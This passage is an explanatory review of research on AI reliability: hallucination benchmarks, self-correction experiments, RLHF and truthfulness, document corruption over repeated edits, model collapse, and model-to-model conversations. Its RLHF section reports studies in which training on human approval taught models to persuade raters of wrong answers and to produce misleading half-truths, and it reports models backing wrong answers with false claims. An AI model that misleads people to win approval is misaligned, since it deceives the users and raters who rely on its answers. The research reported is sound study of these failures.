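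A disagreement rate of 12% is large compared with some of the results. When Opus had search, the judge found that 29.5% of its research claims lacked support. If the judge was wrong about 12% of all claims, always in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 17% or as high as 42%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the uncertainty is probably smaller. Judging errors alone can't easily explain the large drop in Opus's rate with search, but small gaps between models are less reliable.

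The rules are also strict. A claim fails if a source supports most but not all of it. In law, a real case cited with the wrong year or page counts as a source that doesn't exist as cited, so not all of the "missing" sources are invented. A wrong page number would matter to a lawyer, but it is less serious than a fictitious case.

### Hard questions and ordinary work

HalluHard is deliberately difficult because models with search were already scoring near the maximum on easier tests. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects, GPT-5 models have hallucination rates of around 1% even without browsing. HalluHard asks for detailed claims about obscure material, with a citation for each, so a 30% hallucination rate there doesn't mean that 30%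 of what a chatbot tells its users is false.

OpenAI's own figures for business use are far lower. According to Elite Content Marketer, a marketing site, OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 with browsing made false claims 0.7% of the time on business and marketing research prompts, down from 1.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. HalluHard's 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking is more than 50 times as high. Much of the gap probably comes from HalluHard's harder questions and its stricter standard, under which a true claim fails if its citation doesn't support it.

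Legal research falls between these extremes. Some of HalluHard's legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?*, in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. These tools retrieve documents from legal databases before answering, and they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. They did better than GPT-4 on its own, but a lawyer using them would still have had to check every answer. The versions they tested are at least a year older than the models in HalluHard's tables, so current versions may do better.

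Those percentages are shares of answers, whereas OpenAI's 0.7% is a share of individual claims, and the difference matters more as answers get longer. If each claim has a 0.7% chance of being false, independently of the others, a report with 20 claims has about a 13% chance of including at least one false claim.

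## Models checking their own answers, and what human feedback adds

Web search gives a model more evidence, but nobody in HalluHard told the models which of their statements were wrong. Identifying errors usually takes a person, which is slow and expensive. A model that could find its own mistakes by rereading its work would need much less human time. Researchers use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model revising its answer without any new information.

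### Revising with and without the right answer

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains in reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of those gains came from an outside signal. They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review in the context. In one version, software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process once they matched. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

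| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | One review, no signal | Two reviews, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Stopping as soon as the answer is right prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, so accuracy can't fall. The common-sense questions were also multiple choice, so even random guessing would improve with another try. Without being told when its answer was right, GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on these questions, probably because asking it to look for problems pushed it towards a different option.

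The wording of the review instruction also affected accuracy. Llama-2's accuracy on school maths fell from 62% to 43.5% after one instruction but only to 58% after another. None of the three instructions that Huang and colleagues tried on it raised its accuracy.

### Why accurate models have more to lose

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested a single round of revision on 29 models whose weights are public. If A is the model's initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

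change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

Revision improves accuracy only if r/h is greater than A/(1 − A), where A is the model's initial accuracy, r is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the fraction of right answers it makes wrong. If the model starts at 50% accuracy, r has to be greater than h. If it starts at 95%, r has to be more than 19 times h.

When Llama-3.1-70B checked its own answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. Because 89% of its answers were right to begin with, it lost 159 correct answers and gained only 122.

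The formula is another form of the earlier equation for accumulating errors, with h as the error rate p and r as the correction rate c. If Llama's rates stayed the same over many rounds, about 13% of its answers would end up wrong, up from 11% at the start. This extrapolates from one round, but GPT-4 also got worse over two rounds of school maths.

Across the 29 models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Some of the gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43% on school maths, but *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 83% on the same test with ordinary prompting, apparently from the same model. The model's first attempt in the revision experiment was therefore probably unusually poor, and revision may have helped mainly by giving it another chance to solve the problem.

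Huang and colleagues had found something similar in a writing task with required content. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score on this task from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the score was 81.8% before any self-correction and fell to 75.1% after it.

### Defending a wrong first answer

A model can also fail to correct itself within a single answer. The snowballing experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2023 used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which were about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave "yes" or "no" as their first token more than 95% of the time, before any working. In one case GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime and supported this with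 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered that it doesn't.

GPT-4 got only 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT 40%, while random guessing would get about 50%. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so these scores partly reflect a tendency to favor "yes" or "no". The snowballing result doesn't have this problem, because it concerns the false claims that followed a wrong answer.

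When told to think step by step, the models got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But when GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, its response nearly always included a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown that claim separately.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct errors in their own replies as often as errors in a user's message. Tsui placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. On average, fourteen models without reasoning training corrected the error about a third as often when it was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89% of the gap. The likely reason for the gap is that these models had seen few examples of writers correcting themselves. In most of the ordinary training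 sets that Tsui examined, the typical example had no words like "wait" or "however". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

Planted errors may be easier to fix than natural ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. That is far below the 67% and 87% in the snowballing experiments, where the models checked one isolated claim that was easy to test. A natural mistake may survive because the model can't recognise it, in which case rereading won't help. The gap isn't universal either, since *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without reasoning training could recover from errors inserted into their working.

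### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so they are less likely to commit to "yes" and then invent a reason for it. They also check themselves without being asked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

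Much of this checking changes nothing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching their first possible answer to mathematics problems. More than 90% of the rechecks kept the same answer or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra text took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures leave out mistakes the models caught before reaching a first answer, so they understate the value of self-checking as a whole.

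Newer models still spoil some right answers when they review their work. *SIRIS* (2026) had 13 models decide whether to trust recommendations based on a simulation that contained errors, then review their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 31 decisions and spoiled 10. GPT-5.6 Terra fixed 17 and spoiled 15, a net gain of only two. GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by accepting sound recommendations it had first rejected. These results are better than GPT-3.5's, but review still doesn't reliably help some models.

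### When checking should work

Self-checking is most likely to work when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In the logic puzzle SAT, for example, the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula comes out true. Finding a solution can take an enormous search, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found large gains on these puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76% to 94% without turning any right answers wrong, and none of the five models did so on more than 2.1% of the full set. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Haiku's revisions turned 11% of the answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Only 2.5% were right both times, so Haiku seems to have been guessing again rather than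 checking its answers.

A birthday is even harder to check than an exam question, because nothing in a wrong date shows that it is wrong. In Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, a model answers twice and abstains if the dates differ, but this doesn't give the model the right date.

It also helps if the checker makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the answer. Suppose a system keeps generating answers until a checker accepts one. If the checker accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

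A × a / (A × a + (1 − A) × b)

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct (A) and a checker accepts 95% of the correct ones (a). If the checker also accepts 80% of the wrong answers, accuracy among the accepted answers rises only to 64%, but if it accepts 20% of them, accuracy rises to 88%. Lu and colleagues compared pairings of answering and checking models and found that gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked those of a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic.

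Developers can train a model to assess its own answers more accurately. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They had trained the checker on proofs scored by mathematicians. They then gave the proof-writing model a reward of up to 0.76 for the proof and up to 0.24 for an accurate assessment of it. A model that writes a worthless proof and rates it as worthless can earn 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect earns nothing.

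The checker could give a flawed proof the right score but report flaws that didn't exist, so Shao and colleagues trained another model to confirm that the reported flaws were real. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, using many rounds of writing and checking. Self-checking can work very well, but here it depended on human judgements supplied during training.

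External correction can also come from a tool that identifies specific errors. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave models a program that tests whether a web link works and, if it doesn't, whether the Internet Archive ever saved the page. The share of dead or invented links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

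A link-checking tool helps only if the model acts on its results. The much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 48 invented links survived, some through as many as 14 rounds. A working link also doesn't show that the page supports the claim, and in HalluHard, unsupported claims were a more persistent problem than invented links.

### How feedback in training works

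Developers also use human judgement before a model reaches its users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model's weights so that answers with high predicted ratings become more likely. The result depends on what the raters reward and what they can check.

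Wei and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding abstention with a training method called TruthRL. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience's net score does. They compared it with a version that gave −1 for anything except a right answer. The scores came from comparing answers with known correct ones, but they changed the model's weights in much the same way as training on human preferences does. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the context. The abstention figures are the share left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

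| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right answers rewarded, all else penalised | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The training method compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention, and both score −1, the model learns no preference between them. Under TruthRL the abstention scores 0 against an average of −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the group instead contains one right answer and one abstention, the average is 0.5, so the model becomes less likely to abstain. This scoring therefore trains the model to abstain on questions it can't answer and to answer those it can.

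Training for accuracy alone can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Wei and colleagues sampled several answers from Llama before any extra training and took the most common one. Hallucination fell as they sampled more, so the spread of answers evidently carried some information about gaps in the model's knowledge. After training that rewarded only right answers, sampling more helped much less and the model almost never abstained. This fits Kalai and colleagues' point that later training weakens calibration, though it isn't a direct measurement.

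### When raters reward what sounds right

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer a confident, complete answer to a hedged one, so RLHF teaches models to sound sure. In the best-known experiment on this danger, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, then gave people three minutes to judge each one. After RLHF, people approved more answers, but the model was hardly more accurate. In one version, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

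That evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether the answer was true.

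Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so it may also have depended on the older model. They didn't repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead.

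Other results are mixed. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but on one set of tests it also increased unverified claims, vague wording and misleading half-truths. Wei and colleagues used RLHF as a comparison for TruthRL. With RLHF, Llama's average hallucination rate over four question sets rose from 53% to 58% without retrieved documents but fell from 54% to 50% with them. Feedback seems more likely to improve accuracy when both the model and its rater have access to the evidence.

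### Why trained models still need correction

Even good feedback in training doesn't replace correcting a statement during use. Training changes a model's general habits, such as how readily it abstains on obscure questions, but it ends before the user's conversation begins, so nobody has rated the answer the model is about to give. If the model says a meeting is on Tuesday and the user replies that it's on Thursday, the user has supplied a fact that the training never contained. That correction applies to one statement and lasts only while it stays in the context, unless the system saves it.

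In the simple model of accumulation, better training lowers the error rate p but doesn't supply the correction rate c, so false statements still build up, but more slowly. Agents don't always accept corrections. Training can make them more likely to do so, but someone or something outside the model still has to notice the error.

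## Text rewritten many times: documents, translations and training data

Errors can build up in a document as well as in a conversation. If someone has a model reorganise a spreadsheet and then reformat it, the second edit starts from a file that contains any mistakes from the first. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers released in April 2026, measures how much of a document remains intact after a long chain of edits when nobody checks it between edits.

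### How DELEGATE-52 works

Researchers usually need a correct version to grade an edit against, and writing one for every edit in 52 professions would be very expensive. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this by pairing every edit with an instruction that undoes it. A model that follows both instructions perfectly reproduces the original document, so its output can be checked against the original.

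One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category. In a new session, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. It doesn't receive the original again, so if it dropped a reimbursement while splitting the ledger, it can't recover that entry. Software compares the merged ledger with the original and scores it. The next pair of instructions, perhaps converting the amounts to euros and back, starts from the merged ledger with any errors still in it. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. Most documents have only five to ten pairs of edits, so some pairs are repeated.

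The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each profession so that only harmful changes would lower the score. For recipes, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not.

A round trip can hide some mistakes. If the model files a taxi fare under food, merging the files may remove the error. A model could even get a perfect score by returning the ledger unchanged. To see how often models skipped the edits, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps, and it judged that the models had at least partly attempted 93.8% of them. About one step in six was only partly attempted, and partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. The method also leaves out edits that can't be reversed, such as cutting a report down to one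 page.

### What happened to the documents

The table shows the average score for six of the 19 models, where 100 means the document came back intact. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
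| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models, the leading ones of early 2026, had corrupted about 25% of the content on average after 20 interactions, and the average for all 19 models was about 50%. These percentages are drops in a weighted score, so 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. A short test would have missed much of the difference between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

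A few severe failures caused most of the damage to individual documents, although the averages suggest steady wear. Round trips that lowered the score by 10 points or more accounted for 81% to 97% of the damage, depending on the model, and many other round trips were nearly perfect. The better models made these severe errors later and less often. Damage that occurs this way is hard to catch with spot checks. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a severe failure in the first round trip, so a user who carefully checked only that one would usually have been reassured, in many cases wrongly.

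The kind of damage also changed as models improved. In GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, over 70% of it was missing content, which a user might notice because the document gets shorter. In the Claude 4.6 models, only about a quarter was missing content, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. Another model may also fail to notice the damage. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely damaged documents matched the originals, and among documents of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's own scores. It tended to rate documents too highly when they superficially resembled the originals.

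Computer code held up far better. In Python, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions, a score the researchers count as ready for unsupervised work. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Documents with repetitive structure and many numbers generally held up better than ordinary prose. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more damage than local ones.

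All of these models have since been replaced. The score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, so current models probably do less damage than the table suggests.

### Longer chains, longer documents and irrelevant files

When the researchers extended the chain to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9 at the 20th to 58.7 at the 100th. It was still falling, but much more slowly than at the start. The loss had already begun to slow within the first 20 interactions. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in its first round trip, and ten round trips at that rate would have left about 56%, but 71.5% remained.

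Part of the reason may be that the edits started to repeat. In a separate experiment, models made the same edit and its reversal ten times. GPT-5.4 scored about 87 at the end, compared with 67 when it cycled through different edits on the same documents. A model repeating one edit seems to reach a version of the document that it can reproduce, while a new kind of edit brings new kinds of error. A real user who keeps asking for different edits might therefore see more damage than occurred in the 100-interaction chain.

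Scores were much lower for longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. This comparison covered only five fields and one model, though the trend was clear.

The main test also put irrelevant files in the context, such as the non-profit's reimbursement policy alongside its ledger. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip but by 6.3 after ten. Retrieval often brings back documents that the task doesn't need, and a developer who tested a single edit could easily conclude that they were harmless.

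### Would better tools have prevented it?

In the main test, the model wrote out the whole document again after every edit and could change something by accident each time. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code, all four did worse, by about 6 points on average, even though a program can move a line of text without retyping it. GPT-5.4, the best of the four, dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. It fell 5 points behind in the first round trip, and the gap then narrowed slightly.

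This finding drew the most criticism. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the commenter simonw pointed out that the setup had no command for replacing or inserting text, so a model using its "write file" tool had to retype everything. Good coding agents have such commands, so simonw thought the result reflected the tools more than the models. The models could have made small changes with code, though, and GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for GPT-4.1.

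Other commenters on Hacker News doubted that a replace command would help much. One, who develops coding agents, was sceptical that it is more accurate than a full rewrite, and another thought that agents use it mainly because it is faster and cheaper. A commenter also complained that the researchers hadn't tested people on the same tasks. This is a fair criticism, although a person would normally cut and paste the ledger entries instead of retyping them.

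The criticism is strongest for small edits. A replace command can correct a date in a 20-page contract without changing the other pages. The criticism is weaker for the edits in DELEGATE-52, such as splitting a ledger by category, which affects every entry. A tool that copied entries exactly would still prevent typing errors, but the model would have to decide where each entry goes. The researchers avoided tasks that a short program could complete on its own.

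Microsoft accepted part of the criticism in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It called the benchmark a stress test and said the benchmark's simple tools didn't represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised software. That is plausible, but the reply gives no measurements of how much such systems help.

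Some developers have proposed limiting what an edit can change. *PatchWrite* (2026) confines each edit of a manuscript to a marked span and keeps it only if the document still compiles and its numbers match the evidence. In a stress test with scripted faults in short articles, its preservation score was 1.00, against 0.00 without the safeguard. The safeguard can therefore block known faults, but it had not yet been tested on full-length papers with several models. *RevGuard* (2026) has one model propose which parts of a document an edit may touch and another check the proposal, and ordinary code then sets the limits. An agent asked to change a paper's title can't also delete a citation. Neither approach helps much when an edit has to touch the whole document. In that case, the best protection is an untouched copy of the original and a program that compares it with the edited version.

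### Translating a text there and back 100 times

Changes to a fact are easier to follow in a chain of translations than in DELEGATE-52's document scores, because each version is meant to say the same thing as the one before. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times.

In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the lorry at a bend and wrote off a car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated the item into Thai and back. After two round trips the story was nearly intact, though the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock, and there had been an explosion. The model was given only the latest version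 at each step, so once the lorry had become a bus, the context contained nothing that could correct the error.

To measure this, the researchers split each text into separate factual claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. The choice of language mattered most. For news stories, facts disappeared roughly five times as fast in translation through Thai as through French, with both Llama and Mistral-7B. The rates for German and Dutch were nearly as low as for French, while Vietnamese and Chinese fell in between. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen less training text in some of these languages. Similarity to English could also explain the pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

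Llama also kept more facts than Mistral in nearly every comparison. Mixing the two gave a result between them for Thai but didn't help for French, so adding a second model was no substitute for using a better one. In the hardest chain, each round trip passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German. Only about 5% of the facts were left after ten rounds and 4% after 100, and the loss slowed because so few facts remained.

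Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, had a strong effect. When Llama translated through French at a temperature close to zero, it lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then almost none. At a temperature of 1, it lost facts fastest and kept losing them throughout. The strictest prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or change any detail, also preserved more facts than a bare request to translate. These two tests used only 30 news stories and one small model, so they show the direction of each effect more reliably than its size.

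### Why a chain sometimes settles

At zero temperature, a model always picks the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output, apart from small technical variations. When a model keeps rewriting its own output, if a sentence comes up a second time, the rewrites repeat in a loop. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that this usually happened within a few steps. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B's rephrasings alternated between "start" and "begin".

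With some randomness, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer, often throughout the 50 rounds. Changing the instruction or the model between rounds also increased variety. This fits the DELEGATE-52 result, where repeating one edit did far less damage than alternating between several.

However, a chain can settle on a sentence that already contains a mistake, and at zero temperature it will then repeat that mistake forever. Geng and colleagues mainly measured how much the wording changed, so their result explains why low temperature stops further losses, but not how many facts are lost in the first few steps. An agent that keeps rewriting its own memory faces the same problem. A more reliable remedy is to return to the source, for example by translating from the original text each time instead of from the latest version.

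### When the output becomes training data

The same loop can run through a series of models if each one learns from text the previous one wrote. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Rare cases are lost first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 in human writing mentions a particular disease, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 10,000 sentences for the next model to learn from, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. The next model then has no evidence that the disease exists, and later models can't recover it from that text.

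*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the output of the last. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance declined only slightly. Mohamed and colleagues review an earlier finding that repeated training on synthetic text also reduces linguistic diversity, particularly in creative writing.

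The simplest version of this process needs no language model. Imagine that adult heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Somebody measures 100 people, calculates the mean and spread, and throws the measurements away. For the next generation, they draw 100 artificial heights from a bell curve with those values, calculate a new mean and spread, and repeat.

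Each sample's mean is slightly off, and each generation starts from the previous one's error. With n heights per sample and an original standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error in the mean after t generations is

t × σ² / n

After 100 generations with 100 heights each, this equals σ², so the root-mean-square error in the mean is a full 10 cm.

The spread behaves less obviously. Each generation multiplies the variance, the square of the standard deviation, by a random factor that averages 1. It might seem that the variance should stay about the same, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original. Over many generations these small losses add up, and the typical variance is about

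σ² × e^(−t/n)

After 100 generations the typical standard deviation is therefore about 6 cm instead of 10. Even if the mean hadn't moved, the share of people taller than 190 cm would have fallen from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,300. After 1,000 generations the typical standard deviation is under a millimetre, and the artificial people are all almost the same height.

Larger samples slow this down but don't stop it. With 10,000 heights per sample, the same shrinkage takes about 100 times as many generations.

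### Keeping the original data

Now suppose that nobody throws anything away. Each generation adds 100 artificial heights to the pool and calculates the mean and spread from everything in it, including the 100 real measurements. The second batch makes up half of the pool when it arrives, the third a third and the tenth only a tenth, so each new batch moves the mean less than the one before. The expected squared error is then at most about

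(σ² / n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = (σ² / n) × π²/6

The sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. In the height example, the error in the mean starts at about 1 cm and never rises above about 1.3 cm. The spread also stays close to its original value. Both hold even though the real measurements make up a shrinking share of the pool.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data. The error kept growing when each generation's data replaced the earlier data. When they added the new data to the earlier data instead, the error stayed within a bound, which they proved has the same factor of π²/6. They found the same contrast in experiments with small language models and with models that generate images and molecules.

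Keeping all the data also means training each generation on more of it, which takes more compute. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the data but trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of it. Performance still declined, but slowly, whereas it collapsed rapidly when they discarded the old data.

Although the error stays bounded, adding artificial heights doesn't reduce it. After 100 generations the pool holds 10,000 heights. If they were all real measurements, the error in the mean would have fallen to 0.1 cm. Instead it is slightly worse than the original 1 cm, because the artificial heights contain no new information about people. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a related result for regression, where even one synthetic example in 1,000 can stop ever-larger training sets from improving the result. This is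 consistent with the bound, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

### What this means for real training

Developers have little reason to train in the way that causes the worst collapse. They can keep their old human text, filter what they add, and have models rewrite existing documents instead of inventing new ones. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research and argued that several of the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data. Synthetic text can also add something new if an outside check, such as a program that tests whether code runs, supplies some correction by selecting what to keep.

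The largest direct test gives mixed but fairly encouraging results. Feiyang Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of human and synthetic text (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text caused no decline at the scales they considered realistic, but mixtures with textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The models went through only one round of training on synthetic text, so the experiment gives little evidence about what would happen over many generations.

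## Two models talking with no person present

When two models talk with no task to finish and no person to change the subject or point out a mistake, their conversation often ends in repetition or settles into a style that depends on which models are talking. Unlike the models in a chain of translations, they also have no source text to preserve.

### Fifty conversations from fifty opening sentences

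In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (2025), Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues had Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B take turns continuing a text, 25 times each. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not trained further as chatbots. Each conversation began with a single sentence from Wikipedia, a news story, a scientific paper, a novel or a list that GPT-4o wrote.

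Of the 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive. One began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and then turned into a list of places the models liked to go: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office. Once a phrase began to repeat, both models usually kept repeating it until the conversation ended. The other 15 conversations did not loop, but some of them left their subject or switched abruptly to code, lists or numbers.

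The set-up made loops likely. Each model saw only the other's latest output, which was at most 50 tokens long, so once that output became repetitive, the model had only repetitive text to continue. Both models were also old and small by the standards of 2025.

### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, Anthropic described connecting two copies of the model with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Both copies could see the whole conversation. In 90% to 100% of conversations, they soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages.

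Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" appeared in all but one, about 54 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this ending an attractor, a mathematical term for a state that many different starting points lead to and that is hard to leave. Opus 4 reached the "bliss" state from very different starting points. In automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network. But when the two copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before anything spiritual came up.

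Later Claude models end these conversations differently. For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several models. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those from models in the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with the two copies repeatedly discussing their inability to stop talking.

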